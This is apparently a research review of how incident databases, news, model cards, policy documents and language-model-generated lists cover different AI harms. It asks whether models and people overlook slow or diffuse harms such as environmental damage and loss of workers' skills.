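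Malicious actors are the largest domain in the tracker, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the vast majority of incidents in this domain are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The AI systems involved are most often used to generate deepfake videos. In an earlier version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative counted no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year.

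The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents involving fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by unreliable or incapable systems fell. Fraud may really have increased, since tools for faking voices and videos have become much better and cheaper. Whatever the reason, a drafting tool that retrieves recent incidents will find more deception and fewer malfunctions than one that retrieves older incidents.

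The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, matched the reviewers' final joint ratings at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. Ten incidents is a very small sample, but the result suggests that the tracker's severity ratings are uncertain even when the model performs well, which matters to anyone copying them into a risk register.

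### What developers write about their models

Developers often publish a model card, a short document that describes a model and its limits. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) downloaded all 461,181 cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. In 52,983 cards, the developer had left the template's request for information about risks in place. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract the risks from the 2,672 cards with distinct sections, then removed duplicates by hand, leaving 2,863 risks.

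Many of these risks are narrow, such as trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) or a bias towards female anime characters. Others are too vague to use, such as a warning that the model "makes mistakes".

Rao and colleagues then compared the model cards with 967 risks from the repository by Slattery and colleagues and with 869 cases from the AI Incident Database. For this comparison they counted all 37,401 mentions in the cards, including copies. The table shows their results beside those of the six-country news study. Because an article can cover several domains, the news column gives each domain's share of all domain mentions, so that it adds up to 100% like the other columns.

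| Domain | News | Incidents | Researchers' lists | Model cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 22% | 22% | 17% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 13% | 13% | 6% | 10% |
| Privacy and security | 10% | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 24% | 4% | 18% | under 2% |
| Over-reliance and loss of agency | 6% | 2% | 7% | 0.6% |

The two remaining domains, discrimination and AI system failures, together make up 26% of the news mentions, 51% of the incidents and 81% of the mentions in model cards. Developers mostly write about faults they can observe in testing, whereas researchers give much more space to effects on society.

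News reports and incident databases have the same shares of malicious use and misinformation but very different shares of socioeconomic and environmental harm. Rao and colleagues, following earlier work, attribute the low figure for incidents partly to slow, systemic harms being less likely to reach the news. The news study doesn't support this for economic harms, which journalists cover often. A likelier explanation is that an article about, say, falling wages for translators describes no single event that a database could record. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different periods and used different prompts to sort the harms.

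Rao and colleagues also conclude that developers and researchers both neglect fraud and manipulation. The evidence is strong for developers. Malicious use accounts for 4% of the mentions in their cards, compared with 22% of incidents. One card for a text-to-video model warns that it "outputs realistic faces" but does not mention what a criminal might do with them. For researchers the figure is 17%, which is much closer to 22%, and the difference shows neglect only if the incident database is the correct standard. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the database may reflect biases in media coverage. If it contains too many deepfake scams, the researchers' lists could be more accurate.

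Some drafting tools, such as RiskRAG, retrieve text from both model cards and incident reports. Combining them would do little to fill gaps on socioeconomic harm, the environment or over-reliance, because both contain little about these topics. It would help much more with fraud, which is rare in model cards but common in incident reports.

### Laws and policy documents

The MIT AI Risk Initiative had a language model rate how well about 1,000 government documents cover each of the repository's 24 subdomains. Most of the documents were American, and most of those came from the federal government. The five subdomains with the most coverage were security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems, governance failure, unreliable or incapable systems, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The five with the least were the welfare and rights of AI systems, risks from interactions between AI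 systems, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, the concentration of power, and environmental harm.

The slant in these documents is hard to describe as a preference for vivid harms, because transparency and reliability are dry subjects. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that coverage may depend on how mature a topic is in policy debates and whether lawmakers already have a legal or technical framework for it. The model also tended to overstate coverage when a document used governance language, which may have inflated the figure for governance failure.

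Policy documents can fill some gaps in the incident record. They cover security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems more than most other subjects, yet these account for only about 1% of the incidents that Rao and colleagues classified. Such attacks are sudden and can be serious, so the record doesn't lack them because they are slow or diffuse. Companies may be keeping them quiet or may not notice them.

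### Does the record favour the spectacular?

Whether spectacular harms dominate these sources depends on what counts as spectacular, but catastrophes do not dominate any of them. Existential risks appeared in half as many news articles as cognitive risks, and left-biased American outlets very rarely mentioned AI advising terrorists on biological weapons. Five of the 499 incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* involved loss of life. A database of past events cannot include catastrophes that have not happened, so their absence is no reason to leave them out of a taxonomy.

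Much of what incident databases record is deliberate deception of an identifiable victim, such as the use of a cloned voice to trick a company into paying a criminal. Such cases make good stories, but this kind of fraud may also be very common. Without an independent count of how often each harm occurs, these studies cannot establish that fraud is overrepresented.

The studies also count topics without measuring how dramatically the articles cover them. An article predicting that half of all office jobs will suddenly disappear would count as coverage of socioeconomic harm, and so would a dry report on wages. A model that learned from the dramatic articles might list unemployment but overlook slower changes, such as employers giving junior staff less interesting work.

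Several neglected harms are diffuse or chronic, but others are not:

| Harm | Character | Scarce in | More common in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage | Diffuse and chronic | News, incidents, model cards, policy documents | Researchers' lists, though only 3% |
| Job loss and worse working conditions | Diffuse, often chronic | Incidents, model cards | News |
| Over-reliance and loss of agency | Chronic | Incidents, model cards | Researchers' lists, news |
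| Attacks on AI systems | Sudden, often hidden | Incidents | Policy documents, researchers' lists |
| Fraud and manipulation | Sudden and vivid | Model cards | Incidents, news |
| Several AI systems interacting | New, possibly sudden | Policy documents, researchers' frameworks | None of these sources |

Environmental damage fits the hypothesis best, because it is slow and widely spread, and almost all the sources rarely mention it. Job loss fits only if the draft relies on incident databases or model cards. Interactions between AI systems are probably rarely mentioned because few people had experienced them when these documents were written. An instruction to "include slow and diffuse harms" would not help a model cover these interactions, or attacks that companies conceal.

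Which harms a draft emphasizes will therefore depend on its sources. A tool that retrieves past incidents will tend to supply examples of impersonation and fraud, and may supply few about jobs. If a model works from its general training, or developers have fine-tuned it on news, its training data probably includes a lot about jobs, so it should be more likely to mention them. Both could neglect the environment, although the news samples end in October 2024 and journalists may have written more about AI's energy and water use since then.

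## Counts of the harms that language models list

Several research teams have had language models produce hundreds or thousands of harms and then counted how many fell into each category. These counts bear more directly on salience bias than studies of news reports and incident records do, because a slant in those sources may not carry over to the harms a model lists. However, none of the teams set out to test for salience bias, and the counts depend heavily on the prompts. On the whole, the models did not favour vivid harms. They left out some dramatic ones, produced many slow ones and nearly always neglected environmental harms.

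### One impact for each technology

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, collected 91,930 English-language articles about AI published by 266 news sites in 30 countries between January 2020 and June 2023. GPT-3.5 found negative impacts in 17,590 of them, or 19%, and summarised each impact. It also wrote a neutral description of the technology in each article, covering its functions, users and field but not its drawbacks. This produced 37,689 pairs, each matching a description with one impact.

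The researchers randomly set aside 514 pairs as a test set. They gave the descriptions from these pairs to GPT-4 and to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and asked each for a single negative impact in one sentence. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and the basic version of Mistral-7B on the remaining pairs, then had these models respond to the same test descriptions. All four models date from 2023 or earlier.

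To compare the results, the researchers used a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar content. It sorted the news impacts into ten categories, which the researchers named. They then labelled the models' impacts by hand with the same categories. The table includes GPT-4's representation ratios against the test set.

| Category | News (test set) | GPT-4 | GPT-4's ratio | Mistral-7B-Instruct | GPT-3, fine-tuned | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned |
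|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal impacts | 42.0% | 26.7% | 0.6 | 25.3% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 23.7% | 1.4 | 16.9% | 13.0% | 9.9% |
| Economic impacts | 9.9% | 24.5% | 2.5 | 33.5% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| Accuracy and reliability | 7.2% | 9.3% | 1.3 | 7.0% | 11.2% | 8.8% |
| AI governance | 7.2% | 0.8% | 0.1 | 0% | 9.1% | 6.4% |
| Miscellaneous | 6.4% | 3.7% | 0.6 | 8.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
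| Physical and digital harms | 5.3% | 7.8% | 1.5 | 4.7% | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Security | 2.3% | 3.5% | 1.5 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| AI-generated content | 1.9% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Autonomous system safety | 1.2% | 0% | 0 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

Economic impacts, such as lost jobs, had about two and a half times as large a share of the harms GPT-4 listed as they had in the news. GPT-4 listed no harms related to the safety of autonomous systems, a category that includes crashes by driverless cars and civilian deaths from drones. It also listed none related to AI-generated content, which includes fake images and cloned voices.

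For a description of driverless cars being tested in San Francisco and other cities, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct both listed possible job losses for drivers, whereas the fine-tuned Mistral model listed accidents. The first two responses are close to the opposite of what salience bias would predict, because a car crash is vivid and unemployment is usually diffuse. For a description of ChatGPT as an aid to writing research papers, GPT-4 listed a decline in critical thinking, which is a chronic harm. The fine-tuned models listed concerns about the authenticity of the text and the integrity of research.

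The two categories that GPT-4 missed, however, contain only about 10 and 6 of the 514 news impacts, so a few different labelling decisions could have changed the result. The surplus of economic impacts, at about 126 against 51, is much less sensitive to such decisions.

Most of the material on deepfakes falls under societal impacts, along with disinformation, blackmail and fraud. GPT-4 gave this category less space than the news did, which again does not suggest a bias towards sensational harms. But the category also includes biased treatment of people of colour and transgender people, and the study doesn't divide it further, so GPT-4 may have given less space than the news did to deepfakes, to discrimination or to both.

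The low figure for governance may not reflect a real gap. This category covers problems such as the lack of regulation, and one of the fine-tuned Mistral model's entries was about the need for a global regulatory framework. GPT-4's entry for the same description was about fake news. Someone who asks for a negative impact of a technology probably wants an answer like GPT-4's, since a missing law is not an impact of the technology.

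### First choices and longer lists

The test set paired each description with one impact from the news, though an article often mentioned several. The models gave the impact they were most likely to produce first. Suppose that for driverless cars a model would always list lost jobs, then crashes, then surveillance. Given ten descriptions of driverless cars and asked for one impact each, it would name lost jobs ten times and never mention crashes, but it would include crashes every time if asked for three impacts.

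A zero in the table therefore means only that GPT-4 never gave that category as its first answer. People who draft taxonomies ask for many harms at once, so their taxonomies would probably have smaller gaps. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked GPT-4 for five impacts once, when they had it assess their own method. Two of the five were that communities might lose trust in governance and that the model's suggestions might not fit policy needs. GPT-4 could therefore produce impacts related to governance, at least when the description mentioned governance, as this one did.

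Asking for a single answer should also make the impacts a model lists look more concentrated than those in the news. Allaham and Diakopoulos measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is higher when a few categories account for more of the impacts. The news scored 0.51, GPT-4 0.55 and Mistral-7B-Instruct 0.58, so the difference was small even under conditions that favoured a difference. People's answers can be concentrated too. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2026), 79.1% of the answers from participants who had not read model-written stories fell under privacy and well-being.

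The comparison may also be distorted because a program sorted the news impacts while people sorted the models' impacts. This probably had little effect on the main results, because the researchers also labelled the fine-tuned models' impacts by hand, and for most of the larger categories the shares are fairly close to those in the news.

### The news as a reference list

A ratio of 2.5 does not show that GPT-4 exaggerated economic impacts, because the news is itself a slanted reference list. In a shorter version of the study, *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) point out that the news categories lacked alienation and the loss of agency, both of which appear in academic work on AI harms. The fine-tuned models therefore left them out too. A model that listed these harms would get no credit for them in a comparison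 with the news.

For the same reason, the good match between the fine-tuned models and the news does not show that the models' lists are complete. The researchers trained these models on news impacts and then tested them against other news impacts. Some of the fine-tuned models' answers were also not negative impacts (15% for GPT-3 and 9% for Mistral), while every answer from GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct was a negative impact.

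Allaham and colleagues suggest that developers could change the training examples so that a neglected subject, such as environmental harm, comes up more often. This would be useful for correcting a known gap, but someone would have to notice the gap first. It would be easy to overlook in this study because environmental harm has no category of its own. It is in the miscellaneous group, with the cost of training models, information overload and chatbots that inspire false feelings of love, so it accounts for at most 3.7% of GPT-4's impacts, and probably less.

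### Risks of AI agents in 2,078 job tasks

A much larger count concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) took 2,078 computer-based tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. For each task, such as an acute care nurse diagnosing conditions that could quickly become dangerous, they used GPT-4o mini to describe up to five ways an agent could cause harm. They also used it to rate each scenario's severity as minimal, limited, high or critical, and to classify the agent as assisting or replacing the worker. This produced 8,356 scenarios, about four per task.

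The researchers then built a taxonomy, starting from the one in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They had GPT-4o mini match its scenarios to that taxonomy's categories, and added categories by hand for recurring themes that did not fit. They also included 222 workplace incidents from public databases and 11 failures from an experiment in which people tried to make agents misbehave. The finished taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 sub-categories. It is one of the few published taxonomies based mainly on model-written descriptions of harms.

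The table's last column gives the share each category would have in a risk register that kept only the scenarios rated high or critical. These shares are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's rounded percentages.

| Category | Scenarios | Share of all | Rated high or critical | Share of high and critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions | 2,558 | 30.6% | 88% | 44% |
| Capability erosion | 1,782 | 21.3% | 21% | 7% |
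| Operational failures | 744 | 8.9% | 60% | 9% |
| Defective outputs | 666 | 8.0% | 35% | 5% |
| Reputational risks | 518 | 6.2% | 55% | 6% |
| Financial losses | 485 | 5.8% | 70% | 7% |
| Physical risks | 467 | 5.6% | 91% | 8% |
| Discriminatory outcomes | 350 | 4.2% | 89% | 6% |
| Psychological and social risks | 339 | 4.1% | 25% | 2% |
| Strategic failures | 293 | 3.5% | 71% | 4% |
| Employment displacement | 82 | 1.0% | 93% | 1% |
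| Societal functioning risks | 34 | 0.4% | 92% | under 1% |
| Environmental and ecosystem risks | 30 | 0.4% | 84% | under 1% |
| Manipulative behaviour | 8 | 0.1% | 50% | under 1% |
| Geopolitical and security risks | 0 | 0% | – | – |

Capability erosion, the gradual loss of workers' skills and of their ability to oversee the agent, is the second-largest category, even though it is a clear example of a chronic harm. In 1,420 of the category's scenarios, workers stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. Some much-discussed dangers are rare by comparison. Eight scenarios involve manipulation by an agent, and 57 involve made-up information, perhaps the best-known fault of language models.

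None of the more than 8,000 generated scenarios fell under geopolitical and security risks, a category that the researchers formed from a few hundred documented real incidents. This kind of harm was absent even though it is neither dull nor slow. GPT-4o mini probably left it out because it wrote the scenarios about individual office tasks, few of which suggest international conflict.

### How the prompt shaped the scenarios

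The prompt helped GPT-4o mini produce scenarios about capability erosion. It described a framework with three layers and included an instruction to consider each one: the agent's technical capability, its interaction with people, and its wider effects on organisations and society. The framework's description of human interaction includes over-reliance as an example, and 91% of the capability-erosion scenarios are labelled with that layer. A short request for "the risks of AI agents at work" might produce far fewer of these scenarios.

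The layer for wider effects produced fewer scenarios. The framework names society and the natural environment as things that agents could affect, but societal and environmental risks each make up 0.4% of the scenarios. La Malfa and colleagues attribute the small share of societal risks to their task-by-task method. Of the ten published classifications they compared with their taxonomy, seven fully covered societal risks. Someone who relied on the scenarios alone would therefore have found very little about societal risks, which experts usually include.

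Employment displacement accounts for only 1% of the scenarios, even though every prompt concerned a task that an agent might take over. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's study, about a quarter of the impacts GPT-4 listed were economic, and lost jobs were a typical example. The studies used different models, but the difference in prompts is a likelier explanation. Describing a new technology and its users invites predictions about the labour market, while describing a single task invites thoughts about how an agent could get it wrong.

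A drafter could use this difference by asking about the same system at several scales. The housing association from the first section could ask about a single repair request, the staff who handle repairs, and tenants across the country. No study has tested whether the combined list would have fewer gaps.

La Malfa and colleagues warn that their frequencies describe only their own collection and may reflect the tasks, the prompt and the model. Forty-five workers assessed scenarios from their own occupations and gave them an average plausibility score of 4.03 out of 5. The score is reassuring about the scenarios' quality, but the workers were assessing what GPT-4o mini had written and did not look for what it had left out.

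### What happens when a register keeps only severe risks

Organisations often shorten a register by dropping the less serious rows. GPT-4o mini rated 79% of the capability-erosion scenarios as limited in severity, so a register that kept only high and critical risks would include about 374 of the 1,782, out of about 5,095 rows in total. Capability erosion's share of the register would fall from 21.3% to about 7%.

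The full list has nearly four scenarios about lost skills for each one about physical harm, but after the cut, the physical ones would be slightly more numerous, at about 425. An ordinary rule about severity would have removed most of the scenarios about lost skills, a chronic harm, without anyone deciding that skills were unimportant.

Some slow or diffuse harms would keep or slightly increase their small shares, because GPT-4o mini rated 93% of the scenarios about job displacement and 84% of those about the environment as high or critical. The share of psychological and social risks would fall from 4% to 2%. The low ratings went mainly to gradual harms that affect workers one at a time.

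### Are the low ratings mistaken?

A limited rating is reasonable for many of these scenarios individually. If one accountant stops checking how an agent sorts expenses, the consequences are probably modest. Most offices could also lose some skills, such as doing long division by hand, without much harm.

A register that rates each row separately can miss a large loss spread across many people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 300 employees who each miss one extra mistake a year because they no longer check the agent's work. If each mistake costs £400, the total is £120,000 a year. An outage that costs £50,000 might be rated "high" because it happens all at once, while each employee's lapse is rated "limited". The register would then keep the outage and drop the larger loss. Merging duplicates wouldn't solve this, because the 300 similar rows would become one row that might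 still be rated "limited".

Lost skills also make other harms more likely. Erroneous actions form the largest category, with 88% rated high or critical. In 69% of them, the agent is assisting a worker who could catch the mistake, but a worker who has stopped checking is less likely to do so. The more reliable an automated system is, the less its operators practise the skills they will need when it fails, a problem on which La Malfa and colleagues cite research from 1983. A severity rating based only on the direct effects of skill loss leaves out how it contributes to errors rated serious in the same register.

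It is hard to say whether GPT-4o mini misjudged the severity of these scenarios, because no one else rated it. The 45 workers and Gemini 3 Flash, the model that the researchers used as a second judge, scored plausibility, usefulness, novelty and other qualities, but not severity. Nearly all the scenarios about job displacement carry the label for wider effects, as do most of those about societal and environmental risks, and all three categories received very high severity ratings. GPT-4o mini apparently gave high ratings to gradual or widespread harms when the scenario described them on a large scale. Its low ratings for lost skills may therefore reflect scenarios about single workers rather than a general tendency to rate such losses as minor.

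Researchers could test this by having a model rate the same loss of skill in one employee, in a department and across a profession. If the ratings rose with the scale, drafters could fix the problem by stating the scale in the prompt. If the ratings stayed at "limited", the model's judgement would be at fault and people would need to supply the ratings.

### A grid of people and errors

Some drafting tools work through a grid instead of asking the model for a list. *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment* (Zhang, Skoric and Sileno, 2024) describes AFRIA, a tool meant to help with the assessments that the European Union's AI Act requires before organisations deploy certain high-risk systems. AFRIA is based on AHA!, an earlier tool from Microsoft and Harvard whose code is not public.

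A user of AFRIA describes a situation, such as a company that screens job applicants with AI, and names some of the groups involved. GPT-3.5 Turbo adds more. The tool then makes a grid with a row for each group and a column for each type of error, such as rejecting a suitable applicant. For each cell, the model writes a short story about how someone in that group might experience the error, and then summarises the harm.

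Zhang and colleagues produced 2,189 cells for five situations: hiring, loan applications, medical diagnosis, content moderation and workplace message monitoring. They sorted the results by hand into 4,580 harms. About 91% of the cells had a sensible story, and 94% of those contained a plausible harm to the right person. The tool did much worse at identifying which fundamental rights each harm affected. Only 58% of those answers were sound in a smaller sample of 168 cells, and the model often misnamed rights.

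The kinds of harm that GPT-3.5 Turbo listed changed with the situation. It listed significantly more losses of opportunities or resources for hiring and loans. It listed more harm to well-being and more legal and reputational harm for medical diagnosis, and more damage to social relations for the monitoring of messages. The model evidently did not list the same few famous harms for every topic, which an extreme salience bias would lead it to do.

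Some columns specified a one-time mistake and others a mistake that the system makes repeatedly, but the categories of harm did not differ significantly between the two. AHA! had already reported the same result with GPT-3. The comparison covered only categories, so the repeated mistakes may have led to worse versions of the same harms. Still, the result suggests that adding "consider cumulative effects" to a prompt might not bring in new kinds of harm, at least with these older models.

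Naming a particular harm worked better. When Zhang and colleagues specified financial strain in the prompts for hiring and loans, the model produced significantly more harms involving lost opportunities and resources. A drafter who already suspects a gap can therefore probably fill it by naming the missing harm in the prompt.

The grid's rows make it harder to forget a group of people, but each column is a type of error, so nothing in the grid prompts the model to list harms that occur without one. A hiring system that ranked applicants perfectly could still leave recruiters unable to judge an application themselves, and it would still use energy.

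AFRIA's severity ratings were also quite unlike GPT-4o mini's, as its model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rated almost every harm as both severe and likely. Zhang and colleagues looked at these ratings only briefly and did not consider them useful. Because the ratings hardly distinguish between harms, they do not favour vivid ones. Keeping only the harms rated severe would barely shorten a register, and someone would still have to decide which ones to act on.

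### Newer models and the missing environment

No published count appears to use a model released in 2026. La Malfa and colleagues' August 2026 paper used GPT-4o mini, which came out in 2024. The most recent model in any of the counts is GPT-5, from 2025. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) used it in trial runs, but its main lists came from GPT-4.1 mini.

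The researchers studied four uses of AI: a companion chatbot, a talking toy for children, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a hypothetical app for arranging assisted dying. Using a method called the Futures Wheel, the model listed the immediate consequences of a product, then the consequences of those, and finally the effects on society at large. Six copies of the model ran separately, with assigned attitudes to AI that ranged from alarmed to enthusiastic. The researchers added these attitudes to draw out benefits as well, because over 90% of the final consequences in an early trial had been negative.

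Experts later assessed 110 of the resulting risks, which another model, OpenAI's o3, had sorted into six categories:

| Category | Companion chatbot | AI toy | Griefbot | Assisted-dying app | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 16 | 21 | 14 | 11 | 62 (56%) |
| Legal | 4 | 3 | 11 | 7 | 25 (23%) |
| Technological | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 (8%) |
| Political | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 (6%) |
| Economic | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 (6%) |
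| Environmental | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many of the social risks are slow and diffuse, such as weaker critical thinking among children and the decline of mourning traditions, again largely because the prompt asked for large-scale effects. But the lists contain little concrete detail. For example, one risk listed for the griefbot is that social relationships "increasingly rely on artificial interactions", which would be difficult to assign to an owner in a risk register.

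Environmental harms are rare or missing across the studies. They make up at most 3.7% of GPT-4's impacts, 0.4% of GPT-4o mini's scenarios and none of these 110 risks. Fröhling and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-5 and Llama 3.3-70B in ten runs each. GPT-5 listed about 122 consequences per run and GPT-4.1 mini about 81, but all three models almost entirely omitted environmental effects.

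Over 30 runs of the same request with GPT-4.1 mini, the number of different risks and benefits rose until about the twentieth run and then levelled off. Their distribution across categories hardly changed, with an average similarity above 0.95 between runs. Pooling several lists would therefore do little to improve coverage of a subject that the model almost never mentions.

The prompt may again be partly responsible. Fröhling and colleagues adapted their definition of a systemic consequence from the European Union's code of practice for AI. The definition mentions markets, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, but not the environment. In addition, all four products provide personal support, so their effects on people come to mind first.

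Laypeople and experts who did the same exercise without AI also named no environmental risks. The subject came up only in interviews with seven specialists, in discussion of the electronic waste that mass adoption of the toy would create. The omission is therefore not unique to language models, and a reviewer who also overlooks environmental risks would not correct it.

A more direct remedy is to ask for environmental harms separately. Offering them as one option among several, as the prompt in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* does, may not be enough. La Malfa and colleagues' framework also referred to the natural environment, but GPT-4o mini wrote only 30 scenarios about it.

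## Workshops and user studies of people listing harms with a model

The counts in the previous section came from models working alone, but people usually choose, edit or add to what a model lists. Five studies observed people doing this and give some evidence on whether people and models overlook the same harms. A harm that both overlook will be missing from the finished taxonomy.

### Ten workshops with and without a model

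For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia ran ten workshops with 54 people in the summer of 2025. Each team listed the benefits and risks of one AI system and proposed ways to reduce the risks. Six teams worked on a chatbot companion that gives emotional support, and four on a system that monitors kidney patients and allocates transplants. Half the teams had a panel of tools, mostly running on GPT-4.1, beside their shared online board. The tools could suggest a risk, give a short hint, sort the team's notes into groups or find related incidents.

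Five people then scored each entry. The researchers call them experts but hired them through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, and required only that they use AI often and work in law or AI engineering. The raters did not need medical knowledge, so their scores for the kidney system deserve less trust. The scores in the table are averages for risks only.

| | Chatbot, with tools | Chatbot, without | Kidney system, with tools | Kidney system, without |
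|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| People | 15 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| All entries | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |
| Plausibility (1–5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Likelihood (1–7) | 4.83 | 4.40 | 4.88 | 4.99 |
| Severity (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Uniqueness (1–3) | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
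| Novelty (1–3) | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

For the chatbot, teams with tools produced 48% more entries than teams without them, but about half of the increase was in benefits. They listed 20% more risks, which matter most for a harm taxonomy. For the kidney system, Govers and colleagues report 22% more entries, but the counts in their table give 41%. The 22% matches the increase in benefits alone. Teams with tools listed 10% more risks, but they had three more members in total, so they listed fewer risks per person (3.3 versus 3.8). With only two or three teams in each group, one talkative team could account for much of any difference.

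Fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the model. If the share was close to a quarter in the chatbot workshops, the model wrote about 60 of the 242 entries and people wrote about 182, or 12 per person. Teams without tools wrote almost the same number per person, so the model's entries would account for most of the increase. If the share was much lower, the tools must also have led people to write more themselves.

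For the chatbot, teams with tools wrote risks that scored significantly higher for plausibility, likelihood and severity. For the kidney system, only uniqueness was significantly higher, meaning the risks were more specific to that use of AI. A higher average severity is not always an improvement, since a team could raise it by leaving out common but minor harms. The scores also don't measure coverage, so a list of twenty well-described privacy risks could do well on all of them and contain nothing about dependence on the chatbot.

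Members of the chatbot teams with tools also felt more confident about assessing risks (3.80 out of 5, compared with 3.03). It is unknown whether their lists had fewer gaps, so some of this confidence may have been misplaced.

### Slow harms and the model's suggestions

The observation most relevant to salience bias is that the risks people wrote were "more systemic and longitudinal" than the model's. People wrote more about effects on society and over time, while the model mostly wrote about what an AI system can or cannot do. If this pattern is general, people should be a better source of diffuse and chronic harms than GPT-4.1. However, the researchers noticed this theme while reading the entries and did not count the entries of each kind, so the size of the difference is unknown.

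The prompt may explain much of it. As described in the first section, the tool prompted GPT-4.1 for one specific risk in under ten words, with a tag from six fixed categories. A slow harm can fit the word limit ("erodes users' social skills over years of daily use"), but both of the prompt's examples of good answers were about discrimination in hiring. One of them, misjudging résumés with non-English names, is a plain failure of the model. GPT-4.1 may have produced more risks like these.

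People often had instructions that led them towards slow harms. Four of the ten teams used the Futures Wheel, which works outwards through three rings of consequences. The model's prompt included the method's name but not its steps. When Fröhling and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the steps, it listed many slow social harms. La Malfa and colleagues got many scenarios about lost skills from GPT-4o mini with a prompt that mentioned over-reliance. The observation is therefore weak evidence about GPT-4.1 itself, though a useful warning about short prompts.

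The division between human and model risks is also less clear than it sounds. The prompt behind the tool's hint button listed possible gaps, including environmental impacts, economic displacement and social inequality, and the button returned hints of only three to five words. If a team saw the hint "economic displacement" and wrote a risk about it, that risk would presumably count as human-made, even though the idea came partly from the model or from the researchers who wrote the list of gaps.

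Raters may also find slow harms less plausible. In the Futures Wheel workshops on the chatbot, the average plausibility of risks fell from 3.69 in the first ring to 3.55 in the second and 3.32 in the third, while severity stayed at about 3.4 or 3.5. This is reasonable because any extra step in a chain of consequences might not happen. But a team that shortened its list by removing the least plausible risks would tend to lose the most distant consequences first.

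### Harms that people had missed

Two early tools first list a system's stakeholders, the people it could affect, and then generate harms for each group in turn. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes the tool on which AFRIA is based. It uses the same kind of grid and writes the opening of a short story for each cell. In one example, the reader is a job applicant whom the software has wrongly rejected, and the story breaks off at "you may be harmed because". Either GPT-3 or a paid online worker completes the sentence.

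The researchers collected 4,113 answers about five situations from GPT-3 and 98 workers. The two sources produced similar numbers of distinct harms, but not all the same ones. For software that monitors workplace messages, the workers' answers contained 13.7 kinds of harm per stakeholder, GPT-3's contained 14.1 and the combined set contained 19.2. The combined set also had twice as many answers, so doubling either source would probably have produced some of the gain. But across the five situations, GPT-3 wrote more about well-being and poor service, while the workers wrote more about stereotypes, legal trouble and damaged reputations.

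Nine professionals who work on or study responsible AI then listed harms for a situation on their own before seeing the tool's results. All nine pointed out sensible harms in the results that they thought they would have missed. These included less obvious harms, such as a loss of motivation among monitored employees, the mental health effects of being refused a loan, and the stress of content moderators' work. However, the tool's list mixed answers from GPT-3 and the workers, so these harms may not have come from the model. Buçinca and colleagues also do not report how many harms the professionals listed that the tool missed, which would have revealed gaps in the tool.

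Their paper also weakens the previous section's finding that asking about repeated mistakes did not bring in new kinds of harm. The two versions of the prompt in the AHA! experiment were almost identical. One said that the system wrongly judged "a post" to be toxic, and the other said "posts". The researchers acknowledge that this difference may have been too slight to matter. A prompt that described years of mistakes might still produce different harms.

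*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for people who are writing prompts for a new AI product. Google's PaLM 2 model generates a tree of possible uses, the stakeholders in each use and the harms to each stakeholder. Users can edit or delete any of these. Some boxes in the tree contain only a suggestion, such as "increased labor?", to encourage users to add harms themselves.

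To test what people learned from Farsight, the researchers asked 42 Google employees to list the harms of an email summariser without help. Each participant then used one of three aids to list the harms of a different product, and finally listed the harms of an article summariser without help. On average, those who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms for the article summariser than for the email summariser, and those who had used a simpler version without the tree listed 3.00 more. Those who had used a written guide, which combined Microsoft's advice on anticipating harms with a published taxonomy, listed 0.14 fewer.

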